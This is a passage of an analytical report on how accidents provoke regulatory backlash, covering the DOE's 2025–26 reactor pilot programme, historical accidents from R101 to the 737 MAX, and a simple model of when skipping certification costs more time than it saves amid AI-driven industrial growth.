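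Eric Epstein, who has campaigned for stricter regulation of the plant for over four decades, called the restart "a done deal", arguing that nobody would buy fuel if they thought the NRC might refuse. The NRC denies that it has decided. Neither this restart nor the one at Palisades depends on repealing a rule adopted after the 1979 accident, because both reactors ran under those rules for decades before closing for economic reasons.

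### What is left of the restrictions

Rules adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island still govern much of what happens there and at Palisades. Federal and local officials are rewriting the evacuation plan around Three Mile Island and must hold a full exercise before they finalise it. After the accident, the NRC made operator licensing exams tougher and put at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and both requirements are still in place. At Palisades, resident inspectors watched the fuel handling, and nine of the 15 people who took the licensing exam in July and August failed.

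Bans on nuclear power have been easier to reverse than technical safety standards. South Korea's ban lasted five years and Belgium's 22, and Italy's may end after about 40. Governments adopted most of these bans in response to public feeling. When energy became scarce, later governments could drop them without having to show that any safety measure was unnecessary. Japan has loosened its limit on reactor life, but its regulator still applies the earthquake and tsunami standards of 2013. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under those standards.

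Repeal doesn't reopen closed reactors or build new ones. Japan has permanently closed more than 20 of the 54 reactors it had before Fukushima, and Germany is still dismantling its reactors. Belgium has more scope to reverse its closures. Its officials have suggested reopening a third reactor, according to Mediafax, which notes that a restart can become extremely expensive once dismantling has begun. This is probably why De Wever stopped the dismantling before agreeing terms with Engie.

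## The US reactor pilot programme and the demand for AI power

The owners of Palisades and Three Mile Island's Unit 1, both old reactors, need the NRC's permission to restart them. In 2026 a group of start-ups switched on new reactors without an NRC licence. They used a Department of Energy (DOE) programme that President Trump ordered in May 2025, partly to power AI data centres. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to skipping certification for the sake of AI, and it is still under way.

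### Starting a reactor without an NRC licence

On 23 May 2025, the same day as his order to remake the NRC, Trump signed Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he blamed "overregulated complacency" for the decline of American reactor development. He told the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of getting all three to criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary and a little over 13 months away. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, said that a research reactor typically takes at least two years from the start of construction, according to *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), an investigation by the US public radio network NPR.

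DOE could do this because it kept the power to regulate its own reactors when the NRC took over commercial ones in 1975. It had mostly used that power for a handful of reactors on government land. The Atomic Energy Act also exempts from NRC licensing reactors that a company builds under contract with the department and on its behalf, as POWER explained when the programme began. Another law gives the NRC authority over reactors meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. Trump's order avoids this by classing the pilot reactors as research, on the grounds that they will not produce commercial electricity and will only establish whether the technology works.

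That classification is debatable. The stated aim of the Department of Energy's *Reactor Pilot Program* is to "fast-track commercial licensing", and at least one company, Last Energy, is testing the same core it plans to sell. But a company still needs an NRC licence to run a commercial plant.

The NRC is an independent agency that reviews reactors in public. DOE both promotes nuclear power and approves these reactors, as the AEC once did. Trump also told DOE to give each applicant a team that must help it, and that team includes the officials with the power to oppose its application. Every member reports directly to the energy secretary, who is trying to meet the president's deadline. At a meeting with industry executives in June 2025, DOE lawyer Seth Cohen said, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier."

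DOE authorization includes a safety review. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the programme, lists five stages: a partnership agreement, a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis, a final one and a readiness review. In August 2025 DOE chose 11 projects from ten companies, each of which must pay all its own costs, including taking its reactor apart afterwards.

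### The rules that DOE rewrote

DOE sets many of the requirements for its reactors in internal directives called orders. It can change these orders without the public notice and comment required to change a federal regulation. In the second half of 2025, DOE officials rewrote more than a dozen of them and gave copies to the companies, but not to the public. NPR obtained the new versions in January 2026 and counted over 750 pages cut, about two-thirds of the total.

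Some of the deletions are substantial, though a shorter rulebook isn't necessarily a weaker one. DOE removed hundreds of pages of security requirements, loosened its groundwater protections, cut back on record-keeping, and raised the radiation dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation begins. Operators also no longer need to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. That change is worrying because the SL-1 investigators found that nobody at the AEC was clearly responsible for keeping the reactor's safety under review.

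Deleting the principle known as ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", has more support than the other deletions. ALARA required operators to keep radiation doses below the legal limit wherever they reasonably could. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, says that without it companies could use less concrete shielding and give workers longer shifts. Huff thinks the principle is worth reconsidering because regulators and operators have often applied it too strictly. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agrees that it cost the industry money but doesn't think it caused serious problems.

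DOE told NPR that cutting unnecessary regulation would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety". It described the copies of the orders it had given the companies as part of an "iterative effort", although those NPR saw were marked "Approved". It also said that the ALARA standards "have not changed", in the same month that energy secretary Chris Wright approved a memo ending them. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reported that DOE published the orders in February, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

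Days after NPR's first report, DOE also excluded advanced reactors from review under the National Environmental Policy Act. These reviews typically included a public assessment of what an accident could do. DOE argued that the new designs have built-in safety features and hold too little radioactive material to do much harm. In NPR's *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review*, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute calls the exclusion appropriate for some of the reactors. He notes that earlier DOE reactors were found to have no significant environmental impact, and he doubts that written public comments would have changed any outcome. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the new designs need a more rigorous review before anyone builds them, because they have existed mainly on paper.

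### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

Four companies met the deadline, according to POWER (2026), and a fifth followed in August.

| Company | Reactor | Site | First criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares | Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Valar Atomics | Ward 250 | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June |
| Deployable Energy | Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
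| Aalo Atomics | Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Oklo | Groves-1 | Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

Wright said DOE had "surpassed that ask and delivered four!" But Trump had asked for three reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's was outside them. Deployable's reactor also came from a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The location matters because Idaho National Laboratory has a remote site and decades of experience with test reactors, which a new private site lacks. *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026) shows that Valar put its reactor in a tentlike structure in the Utah desert.

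The companies still built fast. Aalo's president said it took eight months to go from breaking ground to criticality, though Freedom Bunker reports about ten. Both figures are less than half of Huff's two years.

### Why a low-power test proves little about safety

The Department of Energy (2026) described Valar's start-up as a "zero-power fueled criticality demonstration", and the Antares, Deployable and Aalo tests were of the same kind. A reactor can reach criticality at almost any power. When few atoms are splitting, the chain reaction can still sustain itself, but it gives off hardly any heat.

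Heat is the main danger in a power reactor, even after shutdown, as at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The power reactor that Aalo is building next will produce 30 megawatts of heat while running and about 1.8 megawatts just after it stops. Decaying fission fragments produce the heat that remains after shutdown. A reactor that has only run at near-zero power has built up very few of them, so it needs almost no cooling after shutdown and contains little radioactive material that could escape.

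For the same reason, a zero-power test shows little about the cooling system, how the fuel behaves when hot, or how the metal holds up over months of use. Chernobyl's reactors became dangerous when their cooling water boiled. The Army's ML-1 reached criticality in the 1960s but failed later, with leaks and corroded pipes. Aalo is testing its fuel and its liquid sodium coolant separately. It plans to pump 60,000 pounds of sodium through a full-scale copy of the plant without nuclear fuel, and then combine the two.

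Low-power tests check the physics of the core. Engineers add fuel in steps and compare the number of neutrons they detect with their model's predictions. Aalo will also measure how strongly its control rods act and how large its shutdown margin is. These measurements matter for safety because SL-1 was already shut down when someone lifted its central rod, causing an accident that killed the people beside it.

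Valar went a little further than zero power when it used its reactor to run an Nvidia chip on 1 July, 13 days after criticality. FOX 13 News' *A waterless AI data center?* gives the reactor's output as 100 kilowatts, at most half the electricity SL-1 was built to supply. In September, Westinghouse ran a one-fifth-scale version of its eVinci reactor at 663°C, from which engineers can learn more about a hot core than from a cold test.

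### Where the programme stands in November 2026

The first tests at significant power are now close. Radiant has shipped its 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor to Idaho, and in late October DOE approved its safety analysis, the first to cover operation at full power. The company was in its readiness review on 19 November and plans to run the reactor for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. DOE approved Last Energy's final safety analysis on 7 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026), but the company has given no start date.

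Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for Mark-1, which it expects to run at full electrical power for several months in 2027. DOE approved only the first step for Mark-1 in October (The Vanguard USA's *Antares signs BWXT TRISO fuel deal for microreactors*, 2026). Deep Fission, which wants to put its reactor underground, received approval for its safety design in August (World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026). Oklo says DOE has cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operation, and the company will use the reactor for research and training (The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations*, 2026).

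No accident or safety violation at any of these reactors appears to have become public, but they have mostly run briefly at very low power, when the worst accidents can't happen. Minor problems may also go unreported, since DOE has reduced record-keeping and raised the threshold for an investigation. Even at Palisades, which the NRC oversees, the public learned about the tipped fuel assembly from a post on Reddit.

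### How much of this is for AI

Trump put data centres first on his list of uses for advanced reactors, ahead of uses such as chip factories, petrochemicals and healthcare. He also cited national security and the loss of American leadership in reactor design, so AI was only part of his justification. AI is more prominent in the reactor companies' plans. Aalo is building a data centre beside its next reactor in Idaho, and Last Energy wants to place clusters of its 20-megawatt units near AI data centres. Amazon, Google and Meta are among the backers of small reactors.

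The pilot reactors can't do much to meet AI's demand for power, because the order covers only reactors that don't produce commercial electricity. A company would need an NRC licence before selling power. The NRC aims to review a new design in about 18 months, so an application filed in November 2026 would be decided around May 2028. Construction and fuel supply could add further delay.

AI companies are also trying to shorten the approval process. Microsoft says its generative AI cut the time-consuming part of Aalo's permitting work by 92%. That figure comes from the vendor, and writing an application faster doesn't strengthen its safety case.

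The link to AI may make the reactors less popular. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026 found that only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of data-centre construction, according to CNA's *Valar nuclear startup partners with Nvidia on data center*. Valar and Nvidia are promoting their Utah project as a way to run AI without using local water or power, and county officials have largely supported it.

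### Using the test data in a commercial licence

In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that could let companies use results from the pilot programme in commercial licensing. A company with a new type of reactor already had two ways of showing that its safety features work. It can now also cite the analyses and test data behind an earlier authorization from DOE or the military. Antares, Radiant and Westinghouse could use data from both DOE and the military, since the Army has also chosen them for its Janus programme.

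Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, an applicant must explain how the earlier work meets NRC requirements and account for any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The second requirement guards against a mistake like the one made with the 737 MAX, when the FAA relied on a hazard assessment of a weaker version of MCAS. A zero-power test would presumably do little to meet these requirements, because it leaves most of a power reactor's safety features untested.

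Valar, Deep Fission and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported the change, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York. Opponents feared that the change could bypass independent civilian oversight and that some military data might be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and that its safety requirements had not changed, and it added a subsection to make this clear.

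The final rule is more cautious than Trump's instructions. He had told the NRC to look only at new risks, not those that DOE or the military had already addressed. The NRC's reviewers can still revisit those risks, but they may not have time. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the rule "is not a shortcut", and he wants repeat designs approved within 12 months. The NRC took almost 42 months to process the design application from NuScale, an earlier small-reactor company.

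The rule was due to take effect on 25 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported that guidance for applicants took effect two days earlier.

### Is it better to build early or to check first?

The Breakthrough Institute makes the best case for the programme in Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*. It argues that many nuclear projects jumped from early experiments to a full-size commercial plant, so they discovered their problems when fixing them was most expensive. It blames this for some of the trouble at Vogtle, the last large American reactor project. The pilot programme moves a design from about step three to step five or six on NASA's nine-step scale of how mature a technology is, and the institute says this is well short of a commercial product. It admits that the 4 July date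 was partly for publicity, but says the deadline pushed some companies to build something instead of spending a decade on paper designs.

This is a good argument for test reactors. De Havilland could have found the Comet's weakness by testing a complete cabin before the plane carried passengers, and a small prototype gives a reactor company a similar chance. But the argument doesn't explain why DOE had to rewrite its rules in private, or why the tests had to happen by a particular date.

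Lyman's main worry is that DOE, to meet Trump's deadline, was "slashing the procedures" that normally establish whether a reactor is safe. The programme looks rushed by the definition used here, since officials shortened known checks to meet a political date. DOE would answer that the checks it removed were unnecessary. Nobody has yet identified a specific safety test that any of the companies skipped.

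The amount of short-lived radioactive material in a reactor core is roughly proportional to the reactor's power, so a 10-megawatt reactor holds about a hundredth as much as a 1,000-megawatt one. This supports DOE's view that an accident would be unlikely to contaminate a large area. Lyman replies that a reactor of any size could have a severe accident. The accident at SL-1, which was smaller than most of the planned commercial units, killed the whole crew but did little harm outside the site.

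Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, said that relaxing safety standards in secret "is not the best way to engender the kind of public trust" that nuclear power will need. Consulting the public would have slowed DOE down. The NRC proposed its rule on test data on 2 April, received 136 comments and finished it in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. A six-month consultation would have used up nearly half the time Trump had allowed for the reactors.

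## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No accident at the pilot reactors has become public, so the programme has no backlash to compare with that in the other cases. The table lists those other cases by date, with an asterisk on each entry that depends on a disputed cause or account.

| Case | Rushed? | Deaths | Stoppage | Lasting changes | Maker or operator | Technology | Eased since? |
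|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, 1930 | Yes | 48 | Permanent | Britain cancelled its airships* | Lost most of its experts | Ended in Britain* | No |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | No | 36 | Permanent | No more passengers on hydrogen | Never carried passengers again | Ended a few years early* | No |
| Comet, 1953–54 | Not at approval, arguably at the 1954 return | 99 | Comet 1 never returned | Fatigue test on a whole cabin | Outsold by Boeing* | Jets took over long routes | No |
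| SL-1, 1961 | Partly | 3 | Up to 2 years for some Idaho reactors | Stuck-rod rule | Army quit in the 1970s* | Commercial reactors multiplied | DOE cut other reactor rules in 2025 |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Arguably | 3 | 20 months | No pure oxygen on the pad | NASA kept its funding | Moon landing in 1969 | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Not clearly | 0 | About 6 years for Unit 1 | Backfits, inspectors, evacuation plans | Lost Unit 2, reopened Unit 1 | No US orders for over 25 years* | Partly, from the 1990s |
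| Challenger, 1986 | Yes | 7 | 32 months | New booster joints | Lost many customers | Flew until 2011 | Oversight had slipped by 2003 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Possibly* | 31 (official) | Permanent in Italy | Safer Soviet reactors, Italian closures | Soviet Union kept similar reactors | Slower growth worldwide* | Italy's Senate backed a return in 2026 |
| Concorde, 2000 | No | 113 | 15 months | Lined tanks, new tyres | Airlines retired it in 2003* | No successor | No |
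| Columbia, 2003 | Partly | 7 | Almost 30 months | Heat shield checks in orbit | NASA bought Russian seats | Retired in 2011* | Retired first |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | 1,232 in the evacuation, by a newspaper's count | Years for all of Japan's reactors | Earthquake and tsunami standards | TEPCO running one reactor again | About 15 of 54 reactors back | Age limit loosened in 2023 |
| Germany after Fukushima | No accident | 0 | 8 reactors closed at once | Phaseout by 2023* | Owners got €2.43 billion | Ended | No |
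| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Bypass more than rush | 346 | 20 months | 2020 certification law | Boeing has a record backlog | Still on sale | Emergency measures only |
| Cruise, 2023 | No clear evidence | 0 | Permanent for driverless rides | Permits suspended for Cruise alone | GM stopped funding it* | Waymo expanded | Nothing to ease |

Only R101 and Challenger were clearly rushed, and some of the strongest backlashes, such as Japan's, followed accidents that haste did not cause. People seem to react to an accident and what it implies about the risk of another, whether or not anyone had hurried. Haste probably matters mainly because it makes an accident more likely.

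Statisticians also disagree about some of the causes. Csereklyei found that Three Mile Island had no negative effect on construction starts worldwide. However, she cites a study by Fuhrmann that modelled whether a country would start building a reactor at all and found a significant effect from both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### Why the death toll is a poor guide

The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, yet airlines are still queuing for the plane. The Three Mile Island meltdown killed no one at the time, but American utilities then ordered no reactors for more than 25 years. Although the accident explains only part of that gap, even the safety changes required at existing reactors and the six-year closure of Unit 1 were a strong response to an accident with no immediate deaths.

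The official response to the Comet's three accidents grew stronger each time, even though the death toll fell from 43 to 35 to 21. Similarly, the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash killed 189 people and grounded it after the second killed 157.

Some researchers have modeled the societal impact of an accident that kills N people as proportional to N^α, where α sets how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. With α = 1, every death counts equally. With α = 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts 100 times as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues drew on several empirical studies and concluded that no formula based only on N was justified, partly because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble.

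This explains the Comet and the MAX well. A single crash in a thunderstorm might be bad luck, but a second unexplained break-up suggests that the fault is in every aircraft. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) also lists repeated events among the things that separate significant regulatory change from cosmetic change. The list, which comes from a conference talk and not a statistical test, also includes the severity of the harm and how closely people think the crisis resembles their own situation. That perceived resemblance can depend on shared technology as much as on distance.

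Within a single industry, pauses are longer after fatal accidents. Fatal accidents stopped American crewed spaceflight for 20 to 32 months, while recent rockets have usually returned to flight within nine months of a failure that killed nobody.

### Which conditions make a backlash stronger

Among rockets, the size of the repair mattered more than how quickly investigators found the cause, and the same seems true of other machines. Waymo could fix its cars with a software update, while de Havilland would have had to rebuild finished airliners. Even a complete repair may not bring customers back, as Concorde's owners found.

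The available substitutes differed between cases, and so did their effects. Cruise's riders could switch to another robotaxi, but Concorde's passengers could only switch to slower jets. Nuclear growth slowed more after Chernobyl in countries with large fossil-fuel reserves, and Qian found that in democracies the slowdown came from longer construction delays. Many countries relied on old reactors in place of new ones. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept reactors running past their planned retirement dates to meet rising demand, and that these plants were more likely to report accidents. Some of that difference may come from the plants' older designs rather than their age, but a backlash against a technology can evidently leave people relying on less safe versions of it.

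Dread helps to explain why reactors provoke stronger reactions than aircraft. In surveys described in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), people rated nuclear power as dreaded and unknown, according to Csereklyei's summary. They saw its dangers as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to affect future generations, while experts judged it very differently. For *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) surveyed a small group just before the accident and surveyed people again just after it. Dread of nuclear power rose, and so did people's sense that they understood the risk, but they rated its severity lower. The sample was too small to support strong conclusions about a whole country.

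The public's fear is more reasonable than the gap between public and expert opinion suggests. Csereklyei puts the calculated chance of a nuclear accident at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million per reactor-year. Up to 2011, the world had two accidents on Fukushima's scale, or about one per 7,250 reactor-years. One of them involved a Soviet design that Western countries did not use, so this rate overstates the risk of Western reactors, but the calculations probably understated that risk.

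Dread doesn't explain why SL-1, a reactor accident that killed three people, had so little effect on other reactors, or why Italy closed its plants after Chernobyl while France kept building. According to GZERO Media (2026), nuclear capacity worldwide kept rising after Chernobyl, though more slowly.

Strong backers can protect a technology after an accident. Congress wanted a Moon landing, airlines had about 5,000 MAX aircraft on order, and France got most of its electricity from reactors. By contrast, Britain had two airships, and R101 was carrying many of the people who would have argued for a third. Germany's nuclear companies also owned coal and gas plants, so they had less reason to fight the phaseout.

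Orders, spending and share of electricity are good measures of a constituency's strength because people can check them before an accident. Judging strength by whether the technology survived would make the argument circular. By those measures, Japan is the main exception to the pattern of strong constituencies keeping their technology in use. It got about 30% of its electricity from reactors and still shut them all down, and its inspection rules explain much of the shutdown.

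### Opponents who were ready beforehand

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, sudden disasters that draw attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, he compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the politics differed by type of disaster. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied how interest groups behave after natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of these events changed which issues dominated debate, and groups often tried to widen the argument or contain it.

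An accident tends to help people who already have a proposal. Senator Kefauver had his drug bill ready before the thalidomide scandal reached American newspapers. Germany had passed a nuclear phaseout law in 2002, so after Fukushima Merkel's government only had to restore something like it. After the SL-1 reactor accident in 1961, the United Auto Workers was one of the few organised opponents of commercial reactors, and it was fighting a single plant in court. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, opponents had been routinely contesting reactor licences for about a decade.

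Commercial rivals can also be ready to exploit an accident. Makarin and colleagues report that the American fossil-fuel industry had lobbied against nuclear power since the 1950s and that its campaign donations rose after Chernobyl. Newspapers that already carried more fossil-fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other papers. The industry didn't significantly change its advertising spending, so any influence it had on the papers probably came through money they already depended on. Editors in coal and oil regions may also have had their own reasons to distrust nuclear power.

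Rules can become stricter without a mass movement against the technology. There was none against airliners before Congress passed the 2020 certification law, but that law left the MAX in service. The permanent bans in these cases came mostly where organised opponents and politicians with something to gain acted together. Csereklyei describes a similar argument by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, that a shock is more likely to bring major policy change when people in power see a threat to their own interests or a chance to advance them.

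People dread nuclear power, it has organised opponents, and fossil fuels can readily replace it. There have been too few accidents to show how much each factor contributed. The safest conclusion is that a backlash does the most damage to a technology that few people depend on and many already oppose.

### How widely government responses vary

*Policy Shock*, a book on how industrialised democracies respond to crises, includes ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. According to its summary, responses range from cosmetic measures that disguise inaction to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. Responses to the accidents in this report vary as much. American utilities set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, Japan replaced its regulator after Fukushima, and Britain wrote a new fatigue test after the Comet crashes.

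Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, a talk connected with the same project, lists eight types of response, including new penalties and funding for research. His examples don't include an outright ban, though bans did the most lasting damage in several of these cases. He also suggests that an accident may seem more scandalous in a safer society. If so, the response to a given accident could grow stronger as a technology improves. That would help explain why two MAX crashes caused so much alarm when flying had become very safe.

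According to Balleisen, regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. His main example is the response to the global financial crisis, and he also asks whether the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 brought only limited or cosmetic change. Rules for machines seem to have changed faster. Britain's fatigue rule came a little over two years after the Naples crash, and Congress passed the 2020 law 21 months after the second MAX crash.

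### Accidents that changed little

These cases are a poor sample for judging how often accidents bring a backlash, because people remember accidents that had consequences. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, admit that their book has the same limitation. They chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to know how it happened, not whether it would. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. They also note that regulation can change without a crisis, citing the American programme to reduce acid rain, which Congress created in 1990.

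Some accidents with machines have also had little effect. In 1969 the core of an experimental reactor at Lucens in Switzerland partly melted. Csereklyei studied this accident and two others, and found no effect from Lucens on reactor construction worldwide. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 and Concorde's burst tyres at Washington in 1979 changed little until worse accidents followed.

Studying only famous accidents can greatly overstate how often accidents lead to a long backlash. Suppose that 20 out of 100 serious accidents lead to one. If 15 of those 20 become famous, along with 5 of the other 80, then 75% of the famous accidents led to a backlash, although the true rate is 20%.

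Rushed machines that never had an accident are even harder to count, because nobody holds an inquiry when a skipped test turns out not to matter. The cases here therefore can't show how often skipping a check leads to disaster. Estimating whether skipping checks saves time requires knowing that rate, as well as how long the backlash to a disaster lasts.

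## Would skipping certification slow an AI-driven industrial boom?

One can calculate how much extra risk a maker could take before the expected delay from a disaster outweighed the time saved, even without knowing how often skipped checks cause one. This threshold will matter more if AI speeds up industry as much as some researchers expect, because regulators would then face many more new machines.

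### The forecast

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could speed up factory building as well as invention. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note, published by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect AI to take over mental work first, because it can learn from documents more cheaply than from physical tasks. Physical production would then speed up in three stages.

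In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and other sensors. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers moving to manual jobs could double output again. They round the combined gain to ten times today's physical output.

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar think that self-replicating factories would start by doubling about once a year. The appendices of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* give two rough calculations of this rate. American factories produce about half as much value each year as their buildings and machinery are worth. If they made only more factories, they would double in about two years, and better management by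 AI could halve that. The other calculation is for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need for new factories stretches this to about a year.

Each doubling would make robots cheaper and the next doubling faster. In the last stage, very small machines could double in number within days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this limit on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. This is the most speculative part of the forecast, since the machines, unlike fruit flies, would have to build mines and power stations.

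Regulation appears only in passing, as one of the "human factors" that could slow the first stage. The doubling times include the time needed to build factories but not the time needed to get them approved. Copies of an approved design need no new approval, so robots could still multiply under strict certification, but the improvements that make each doubling faster would have to wait for approval.

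### How much risk makes bypass a loss

Suppose certification takes T years. If a maker skips it and has a serious accident, regulators stop the machines for S years, and stricter rules then add R years to each of the next n designs, which engineers develop one after another. The accident costs S + nR years. If bypass raises the chance of such an accident by p, it costs p × (S + nR) years on average and saves T. It loses time when

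p > T / (S + nR)

Only the added risk counts, because certified machines fail too. The Comet and the 737 MAX both had certificates.

Suppose T = 3, S = 1.7, R = 2 and n = 4. The stoppage, S, is about as long as the 737 MAX grounding, and the other numbers are invented. An accident then means 1.7 + 8 = 9.7 lost years, so skipping certification loses time if it raises the chance of an accident by more than 3/9.7, or about 31 percentage points. If an accident meant 30 lost years instead, the limit would fall to 10 points. American utilities went roughly 30 years without ordering reactors, but Three Mile Island explains only part of that gap, so 30 years is an extreme case.

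Approval times vary widely. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC finished its technical review for a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that approval of NuScale's small reactor took seven years and cost $500 million. The NRC spent half that time processing the application, so the seven years presumably include the company's preparation.

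| Time certification takes | Break-even added risk if an accident costs 9.7 years | Break-even added risk if an accident costs 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 15 points | 5 points |
| 3 years | 31 points | 10 points |
| 7 years | 72 points | 23 points |

The faster the regulator works, the less a maker gains by avoiding it.

Stricter rules account for 8 of the 9.7 years. If an accident brought only the stoppage, bypass would save time at any level of risk, because 1.7 years is less than three. The result therefore depends heavily on R, which is easy to overstate. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for an American reactor construction permit rose by two years, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. They attribute the increase mainly to workload, since licensing and inspection cases had grown sixfold while staff had grown by half. Anyone measuring R after an accident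 has to subtract delays like these, which would have happened anyway.

The formula also assumes that every serious accident causes a backlash. If only one in five does, the average time lost per accident falls from 9.7 years to 1.9, and bypass saves time no matter how dangerous it is. In the 30-year case, the break-even risk rises from 10 points to 50.

A single maker can usually stay under these limits easily. Suppose that 50 makers each skip certification, and each adds a 1% risk of an accident. Each saves three years and loses an average of about five weeks to its own accidents. But the chance that at least one of them has an accident is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If one accident leads regulators to stop all 50 products and tighten the rules for their successors, each maker would lose an average of about 3.8 years, which is more than it saved. With these numbers, skipping certification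 stops saving the group time at about 37 makers, although each maker still gains by skipping it.

This is the best argument for the backlash claim, but it depends on one maker's accident delaying the others and on how often accidents cause a backlash. If one in five does, the 50 makers come out well ahead, or roughly break even if the backlash lasts 30 years.

### Which delays AI can shorten

Faster progress makes each year of delay a bigger setback. If robots doubled every year, a country that started three years late would have an eighth as many as it could have had, for as long as the growth lasted. But this applies both to time lost to certification and to time lost to a backlash. The break-even risk is a ratio of the two, so it changes only if AI shortens one proportionally more than the other.

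AI is already shortening the paperwork. The Department of Energy says that Everstar's AI tool turned one of the department's safety analyses into a 208-page part of an NRC application in a day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert reviewer found the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. A month saved on one chapter is a small part of a review that lasts years. Dave's slides suggest that requests for information and audits are a bigger target, since they dominate the dealings between the NRC and applicants. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, already sees shorter reviews.

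In a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object that faster drafting misses the purpose of licensing. Engineers write a safety case partly to work out why a plant is safe, and a small mistake in one document can spread into many others. The objection is weaker when AI reformats an analysis engineers have already done, as Everstar's tool did, than when AI writes the analysis itself.

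Better simulation could also shorten testing. It would help most with faults that engineers understand but can't test for in every combination of circumstances. It would have helped less with the Comet, because de Havilland's engineers would have needed to know already that overloading a test cabin made it last longer. For the 737 MAX, a simulator session in 2012 had shown the danger, but nobody told the FAA. Some measurements, such as how radiation weakens a new reactor material, take years however fast the computer is.

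AI might also shorten a backlash. It could help investigators find a cause and engineers design a repair, and because R is extra certification time, AI that speeds up approval shortens R too. If AI cut every delay to a third, the break-even risk would stay at 31 points. But AI can do much less about a referendum, a lawsuit or passengers who have stopped booking. Suppose AI cut certification to one year and the stoppage to six months, but politicians insisted on long public reviews that still delayed each later design by two years. Skipping certification would then lose time overall if it added more than about 12 points of risk. Japan's long shutdown and Germany's exit suggest that political delays would be slow to shrink, so AI probably makes skipping certification less worthwhile than it used to be.

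The 39% figure assumes that the 50 machines fail independently, but they might share flaws if their makers all use the same AI system to design or control them. In the extreme case, where all 50 share one flaw, the chance of an accident falls from 39% to 1%. But that accident would reveal a fault in every machine, giving regulators good reason to stop them all. Flaws in shared software can at least be quick to fix, as Waymo's recall over school buses showed.

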